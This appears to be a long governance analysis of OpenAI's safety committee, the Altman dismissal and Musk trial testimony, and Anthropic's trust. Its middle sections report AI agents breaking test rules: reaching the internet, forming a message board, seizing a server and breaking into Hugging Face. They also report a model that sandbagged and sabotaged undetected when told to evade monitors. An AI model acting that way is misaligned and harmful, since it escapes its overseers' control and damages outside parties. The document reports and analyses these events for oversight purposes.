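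Toner gave a fuller account in a 2024 podcast and then under oath. She testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any single incident. She also said Altman resisted the board's oversight and manipulated its processes. Field reports allegations that he lied or left things out about OpenAI's safety processes, his ownership of its startup fund, and product releases such as ChatGPT.

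McCauley similarly testified that Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that executives were copying a dishonest culture. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had joined the board believing that its structure would let directors resist investors, but that structure depended on management keeping them informed. Murati, by contrast, called her own concerns "completely management related".

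None of these accounts has the directors dismissing Altman to stop a particular model. Toner adds that some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews and launches. WilmerHale's conclusion that no fear about a product prompted the dismissal is consistent with Toner's claim that the board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety. A board that gets its information from the chief executive needs to trust that information to judge whether a release is safe, so "a breakdown in trust" can also weaken its oversight of releases.

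### The trial and its outcome

Most of this testimony comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and gave $38 million in its first years. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

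The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 and ended on 18 May without settling any of this. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed. His lead counsel responded "Appeal", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*, though Musk's team told the court it had not decided how to proceed.

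OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether the nonprofit had kept real control, so the testimony on those questions is evidence rather than established fact. Witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions, but some had possible reasons for bias. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. Murati runs a competing AI developer. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinions on OpenAI's conduct assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. Sutskever, by contrast, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

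The jury also heard from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that OpenAI set up after the crisis. The testimony about 2023 that bears most directly on releases concerns an older, lesser-known body.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, a few weeks before the crisis. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its later deployment in a product. The review included a search for capabilities the developers did not yet know about. The companies had set up the process in 2021 and used it on several frontier models.

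This was much closer to a release veto than anything in the dismissal, because a committee that must review a model before launch doesn't have to threaten anybody's job. But it is unclear how binding a refusal would have been. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an analysis of the two companies' dealings, describes the committee's details as opaque. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

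At least one test with real users seems to have gone ahead without the joint committee's approval. In 2022 Microsoft tried out GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India, who did not know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises Farrow and Marantz's findings that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without the committee's clearance. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi points to a confirmation of the story. Windows Central adds that Altman kept the information to himself at a meeting he attended, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

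If the report is accurate, better rules might not have prevented the committee's failure. Microsoft had access to the model and could release it through its own search engine without OpenAI's help. The OpenAI directors' power to dismiss Altman did not extend to managers at Microsoft. A right to approve releases is therefore limited by the approver's control over everyone who is able to release the model.

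The other dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in early November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, and that his statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo, in a section on Altman allegedly lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's senior executives, thought the review was needed.

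Sutskever conceded under questioning that he had heard the story only from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had opposed that. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Schizer told the jury that, if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model proved safe. Murati's testimony supports the narrower charge that Altman misreported a legal opinion to a colleague, but it does not establish that an unreviewed model reached customers.

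Even the narrower charge matters for release control, because people can avoid a review without defying the reviewers if they persuade colleagues that it doesn't apply. The reviewers and the directors above them might never learn that the question had come up.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its nonprofit board beforehand, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Zilis recalled that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication. The directors had authority over all of OpenAI and no duty to investors, so they could have delayed the launch if they had known about it.

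On 18 December, a month after the crisis, OpenAI published a safety plan stating that the board could reverse executives' release decisions (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). Directors who objected to a launch now had an explicit alternative to dismissing the chief executive.

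## The right to refuse a release: OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could at first only give advice. OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, five months after the company published its plan to let directors reverse a release. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was also OpenAI's chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on how to supervise his own work. Five of the company's technical and policy experts also had seats, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and report to the full board.

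One of its recommendations was to make the committee independent. That September Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. D'Angelo stayed on, as did Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. The committee held this authority "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether it could act alone. The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which may answer the question, but OpenAI has not published that document.

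At this stage the committee depended entirely on the board, which had created it by a vote and could have abolished it the same way.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working in areas such as health care and education, with no more say over the PBC than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. After long negotiations, they agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised version. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions they obtained in return.

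The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the state's terms in a memorandum of understanding that neither side can terminate alone. Delaware's terms are nearly the same. Four of the California clauses directly concern whether a model is released.

The power is plainest in clause 11, which lets the SSC require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Management therefore can't defeat an objection by showing that the model passed the company's own tests. For example, the committee could halt the release of a model that manipulates its users, even though the *Preparedness Framework* no longer covers manipulation. The clause also protects the committee's power from changes to the framework, which the chief executive can amend.

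Clause 9 may go further, because it requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. With a true approval right, the PBC could not launch a model until the committee approved it, whereas a right to halt lets a launch proceed unless the committee intervenes. But "effective" could mean either that the right has to work or that the committee has something equivalent to an approval right. Under the memorandum, the right should also be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI had never described that practice in any detail.

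Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing interests as usual. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and also covers decisions by members of the SSC. A director who votes to delay a lucrative model therefore doesn't have to explain how the delay will eventually pay for itself. Not For Private Gain describes this as the most important of the concessions, but faults the rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying.

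Clause 8 would still allow a director to support releasing a powerful model quickly if the director sincerely believed that doing so served the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University also objects in Claims Journal (2026) that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety. OpenAI had removed references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing, and Ebrahim, in Fortune (2026), interpreted the change as a signal that profits now ranked above safety.

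This objection is weaker than it sounds. The memorandum ties the directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the wording of a tax form. It also requires the PBC to follow the OpenAI Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so at least one of the officials overseeing the deal considers safety part of the mission.

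Under clause 10, the chair of the SSC must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. The chair can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees but cannot vote.

### Class N shares

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds it, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares, or create new shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot, by buying shares, install a board that would cancel the SSC's contract.

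These shares are separate from the nonprofit's 26% equity stake. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the nonprofit could sell its entire stake and still control the board. They present this as a risk investors should know about, but it is good news for anyone who wants the nonprofit to be able to block a release.

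Not For Private Gain found in the certificate of incorporation that shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would be difficult. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the shares that the nonprofit doesn't own, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft's. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements. The vote would become easier to win if the nonprofit sold its equity.

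Class N adds less power to block a particular launch than it seems to, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors are also directors of the PBC. If most of them wanted to stop a model, they could vote to stop it as the PBC's board, without removing anyone. They would be unlikely to remove themselves over a release they supported. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, Class N will mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

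### What counts as safety and security

Both the approval right and the mission-only duty apply to "safety and security", but OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. Aguilar and Bracy note that the PBC's articles of incorporation do not define it. The contract might, but it is unpublished. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it was still in place.

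The release of a major new model is surely covered, since clause 11 mentions releases by name. But a cheaper version of an old model might count as a routine product decision, as might a new tool that lets an existing model spend money or control a computer. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC had any input into OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Most people would say that contract involves safety, but a company could easily classify it as sales. Leaving "safety" undefined makes it easier to get away with falsely claiming that no review is needed, as Altman allegedly did with GPT-4 Turbo.

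The memorandum gives the committee one helpful argument in Clause 8, which treats everything SSC members do in that role as a safety and security matter. Directors must therefore set aside stockholders' interests when dealing with any question the committee takes up. But this does not establish that the PBC needed the committee's approval.

The SSC's power over training and internal use is less clear. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its oversight starts well before release, but clause 11 mentions halting only releases. The committee could argue that pausing a training run, or keeping a model away from staff, is also a mitigation measure. That reading seems reasonable, since the clause lists a halt to releases as the upper end of what the committee can require, though a company under pressure might read it differently.

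OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments to it, so the attorney general knows more than the public does. OpenAI could resolve most of these doubts by publishing the relevant paragraphs, and a definition of "safety and security" seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

### What the committee gets to see

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, receives everything regularly shared with the PBC's board, plus anything else the board gets about safety and security. This right is broad, but it only covers what management has already told other directors. It would not have helped in 2022, when management told the nonprofit's board nothing about ChatGPT before launch. The briefings on major releases and the SSC's power to demand reports partly fill this gap, but someone at the company still has to decide which releases are major.

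Reading the papers is also a lot of work for the SSC's members, who are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit, which had hired people to make grants, had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. When lawyers in the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

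Under clause 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. The committee could ask for a dozen engineers to rerun the company's safety tests, but they would still be the PBC's employees unless the nonprofit used its own considerable wealth to hire outsiders.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

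When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards "virtually identical" and reported that the nonprofit's directors largely deferred to Altman, who is one of them. Three of the four SSC members named in 2024 (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) serve on both boards.

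OpenAI argues that shared directors keep the mission and the business advancing together and avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because the board that dismissed Altman knew too little about the company it controlled, and directors who attend the PBC's meetings will at least hear about its products. But the same people must approve a launch plan as company directors and then judge, as charity directors, whether the launch should happen. The mission-only duty is supposed to make the two roles consistent. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

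The nonprofit also has money at stake. Its equity was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive significantly more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed, while OpenAI sees the arrangement as a way to fund the mission. On a literal reading of clause 8, directors could not justify a hasty release by pointing to the charity's returns, because the nonprofit is itself a stockholder, but they could act on that motive without stating it.

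Clause 14 was meant to reduce the overlap between the two boards. It required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within one year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain still listed the nonprofit-only seat as unfilled in early September.

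On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would have a seat on the nonprofit's board and the SSC, but would be only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he was joining both boards, which would have disqualified the appointment.

Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which is for at least two directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director," is slightly ambiguous. If "current" means already serving in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the PBC's board. OpenAI's own statement that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board fits this stricter reading. But "current"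 can equally well mean in office at the deadline, and an outsider probably serves the clause's purpose better than a director moved from the PBC. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. It complains that OpenAI did the bare minimum, and that the timing, soon after the Hugging Face breach, made the appointment look like public relations.

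The choice of Christiano went beyond the minimum. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

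The SSC now has a member who can follow the technical evidence without much help and has publicly said that slowing down may be right. These qualities probably matter more than the increase from one nonprofit-only director to two. If OpenAI has made no other changes to the committee, directors who also serve on the PBC's board still outnumber nonprofit-only directors three to two.

### Who could overrule or replace the committee

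Management has no stated right to overrule the SSC, and the contract should prevent the PBC's board from doing so. An override is more likely to come from the nonprofit's full board. The committee's authority comes from a document the board signed in 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board kept the right to reverse the committee's decisions.

The memorandum makes the committee harder to weaken, but the protection is uneven. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a material reduction in its Class N rights, but only "advance notice", with no minimum period, before making a material change to the SSC's authority. The attorney general does not have to agree to that change. Abolishing the SSC's power to halt releases would contradict the promise in clause 11 that the committee will continue to have it. A subtler change,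 such as narrowing which launches go to the committee, would be easier to defend, and the public might never hear of it.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, and Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested two delays. Not For Private Gain concludes that the nonprofit has lost a great deal since the old structure, when it controlled the whole business, but has kept far more than OpenAI first proposed.

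The attorneys general defend the result on similar grounds. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the concessions as ensuring that OpenAI will prioritise safety. Both have said they will monitor OpenAI's compliance. Their agreements protect the committee's powers much more than they protect its members.

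The nonprofit's board fills its own seats and decides who sits on the SSC. Altman has one vote in eleven. The other directors who serve on both boards could replace a committee member who refused to approve a release without his help, and several of them have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers. D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, holds a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The PBC's board decides whether such interests compromise a director's independence.

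Kolter's position is only partly secure. The memorandum names him as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay. Any successor would have to be a director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano is currently the only other person who qualifies. To install someone more accommodating, the board would have to recruit a new director or remove an existing one from the PBC's board.

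## What OpenAI's safety committee has done with its power

The SSC keeps its proceedings confidential, so most of what outsiders know about how it has used its power to halt releases comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In an interview around the time of the restructuring (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one.

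Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before final review, and that it had met no pushback.

In his published remarks, Kolter doesn't say which models these were, how long customers waited, or what worried the committee. The two formal requests came at some point in the committee's first two years. His testimony also helped OpenAI, since Musk was trying to show that its leaders had abandoned the charity's mission. But Kolter was under oath, and his account is specific enough to check against OpenAI's own records, so what he did say is probably true.

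The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's power than the formal ones. If a request for data can hold up a model, OpenAI must at least sometimes wait for the committee to finish its review before launching. In practice this resembles an approval right, because the committee can delay a launch just because it isn't satisfied yet. However, a request for data might delay a launch by only an afternoon.

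### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to stop the tests.

| Date (2026) | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and take part in an improvised message board | Leaders of the July response did not know the board existed |
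| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server, which then crashed | Staff rebuilt the server, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the Hugging Face break-in | Staff stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

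The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, less than a week after the restart. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's earlier decision to run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers mattered as much as any of these. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

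The SSC first appears in the public account on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls. It did not say when the first briefing took place. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee seems unlikely to have heard much, because the on-call staff in June did not think the problem serious enough to stop a test, and the leaders handling the July response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

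Even a well-informed committee would have had no release to halt, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit must still answer for the incident, because the agreements with California and Delaware cover safety decisions such as how to test and supervise dangerous models. That is a fair reading, since the agreements give the committee oversight of model development as well as deployment. But the committee can only oversee decisions it knows about, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these decisions in time.

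The SSC's four or five part-time directors can't approve every test, but they could set standing conditions, such as a rule that staff may not test a highly capable model on cyberattacks unless the monitors are running. After the incident, OpenAI adopted roughly this rule for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The SSC could have asked for it earlier, since OpenAI already had the monitors. That criticism is partly hindsight, because OpenAI's own security staff hadn't foreseen the attack either.

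The restart on 7 July was another good moment to involve the committee. A restart is more like a launch than an emergency stop, because someone has to decide that the problem is fixed, and that decision can usually wait a day. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its published outline includes no rule for when to inform the committee.

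### Who ordered the pauses

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its *Preparedness Framework* required.

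The two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed eleven days later applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company had also stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then decided case by case what could resume.

Management probably ordered all of this. OpenAI's statement on the August pause uses "we" throughout and doesn't mention the SSC, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the new measures with the press. OpenAI had recently publicised the committee's role in reviewing the Hugging Face incident, and it was under heavy criticism. If the committee had insisted on the pause, OpenAI would probably have said so to show that its board could stop the company. Confidentiality might explain the omission, but that seems less likely.

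OpenAI also has not said who decided that training could resume. On 26 August, it wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. On 28 August, it restarted a large paused run after adding new safety and security requirements. The evidence may well have been ready by then, but somebody judged that the requirements were sufficient and that the run met them, and outsiders don't know whether that person worked for the company or sat on the SSC.

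The September pause followed the discovery that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped the original run within hours, so staff almost certainly made that decision. It is unclear whether the SSC had a say in extending the pause to eleven days.

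In August, before this pause, OpenAI had given staff more explicit responsibility for stopping work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that safety, security and research teams must pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This rule protects against a runaway test much better than any committee could. It also means that management employs the people who control OpenAI's fastest and most frequently used way to stop a run.

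On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This is the most obvious candidate for a release the SSC blocked, but CBS News reports the decision as OpenAI's own. The committee may have pressed for it, or management may have made it before the committee had to say anything.

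### Astra's release

OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

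Astra was probably the most important release the SSC had faced, but there is no clear public evidence that the committee cleared it. OpenAI said on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the SSC. Company leaders are supposed to brief the committee on major releases, and it is very unlikely that they skipped the first model with a Critical rating. Most likely, the committee reviewed Astra and either approved it or had no unresolved objection by launch day.

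A conscientious committee could have approved Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Work to strengthen Astra's protections had already delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks.

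OpenAI's finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor should have troubled the committee. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the company had just concluded that better monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, and it was now releasing a model that could sometimes evade monitoring.

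Not For Private Gain mentions a rumour that Astra used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety overview confirms that Astra is harder to monitor, but not the cause. If the rumour is true, the choice of technique tested the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. Under that duty, they could have justified the technique by arguing that a more capable model served the mission, but not by arguing that it would earn more.

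The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the SSC six days after the launch, so the committee dealt with Astra without the current member who was probably best placed to judge how serious the monitoring problem was.

### Part-time directors and the people who brief them

The committee's part-time members have no publicly known staff of their own. Not For Private Gain reports that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and as of September it still had no chief executive.

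Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The Hugging Face incident suggests why staff would matter. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for part-time directors to read, so the committee had to rely on someone else's summary. Without its own staff, it would normally get that summary from the company it was overseeing.

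Part-time oversight is not unusual. The audit committee of a large listed company also consists of part-time directors who can't check the accounts themselves, but it has an outside auditor who reports to it directly. The SSC could copy that arrangement without building a large department. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and the groups published their own report. If the SSC engaged such groups itself, it could decide what they investigated and hear their findings before management interpreted them.

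The committee also depends on employees' willingness to report problems, which is one reason OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers matters. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

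The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what they shared and what permission they had. An AI developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially when its files may describe unfixed security flaws, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But METR was one of the groups OpenAI relied on for an independent view of the Hugging Face incident. If staff believe they can be fired for speaking too freely to an approved evaluator, they will tell evaluators less, and may be more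 careful about what they put in a memo to the board.

That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues will react to what they think happened. The SSC could limit the damage by examining the investigation itself and by giving staff a protected way to contact its members without going through management. Such a channel might have helped in May, when one team noticed the agents' message board but the people who needed to know did not find out.

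### A working veto or an agreeable committee

On an optimistic reading, the SSC has a working veto that it rarely needs to use. Management knows that the committee can stop a launch, so it prepares better evidence, fixes problems early, and holds back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before the committee has to refuse it. Two formal requests in two years would then be a sign that the threat works, though outsiders would see very little of the committee's influence.

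A sceptic would reply that a timid committee would leave much the same record. It would ask for a short delay when the schedule had some slack, and management would agree because the delay would do little harm. The committee would gain a reputation for independence without ever testing whether it could impose a serious loss on the company.

Kolter's remark that there was no pushback slightly supports the sceptic's view. Holding back a leading model for weeks can cost a great deal of money, so in a company with thousands of employees you would expect somebody senior to object. If nobody did, the delays were probably short, or management already had doubts of its own. But Kolter may only have meant that nobody questioned the committee's right to ask for delays, in which case we can infer little from his remark about how much they cost.

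Both in the interview and in court, he spoke of "requesting" delays, while the memorandum with California says the SSC can "require" them. This is weaker evidence and shouldn't count for much, because people with real authority often phrase orders as requests to be polite.

The record shows that the SSC can delay a launch, but not yet that it could cancel one, or hold it up for six months, if the chief executive were determined to go ahead. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this, because it exposed a gap in what the committee's power covered, and a committee with a strong veto over releases could have had the same gap.

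The best evidence of whether the committee's veto changed decisions would be what management wanted before each formal request. The veto changed a decision if executives had already approved the launch and then had to alter the model to satisfy the committee, but if staff had already recommended waiting, the committee only agreed with them. It would also help to know whether the committee ever dropped a request because management objected, and whether any member opposed releasing Astra. A single case in which OpenAI missed an important commercial deadline because the committee refused to give way would be stronger evidence than a dozen short delays.

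The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to report annually on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in that report when and how the committee used its authority. Some of the committee's reasons may have to stay secret, particularly those about unfixed security flaws. For each delayed model now on sale, OpenAI could at least publish the date management had planned to launch it and the date customers got it.

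## Choosing the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has much less direct power over releases than OpenAI's SSC. It can withhold approval from a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but it has no general right to halt a launch. Its main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Those directors could overrule the chief executive, so the trust could stop a model through them, but they are free to disagree with the trust.

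### The 2023 design

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already let its directors weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as an answer to this problem. The trust would be a new kind of shareholder that votes for directors without seeking to make money.

Five trustees control the trust, which votes through Class T stock, a class with almost no claim on profits. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they don't gain when the company does well. Unlike most trusts, which exist to benefit particular people, this one exists to further Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, so they have no duty to prefer the most cautious option.

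The trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The AI Lab Watch blog obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter set the deadline for the last stage at 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

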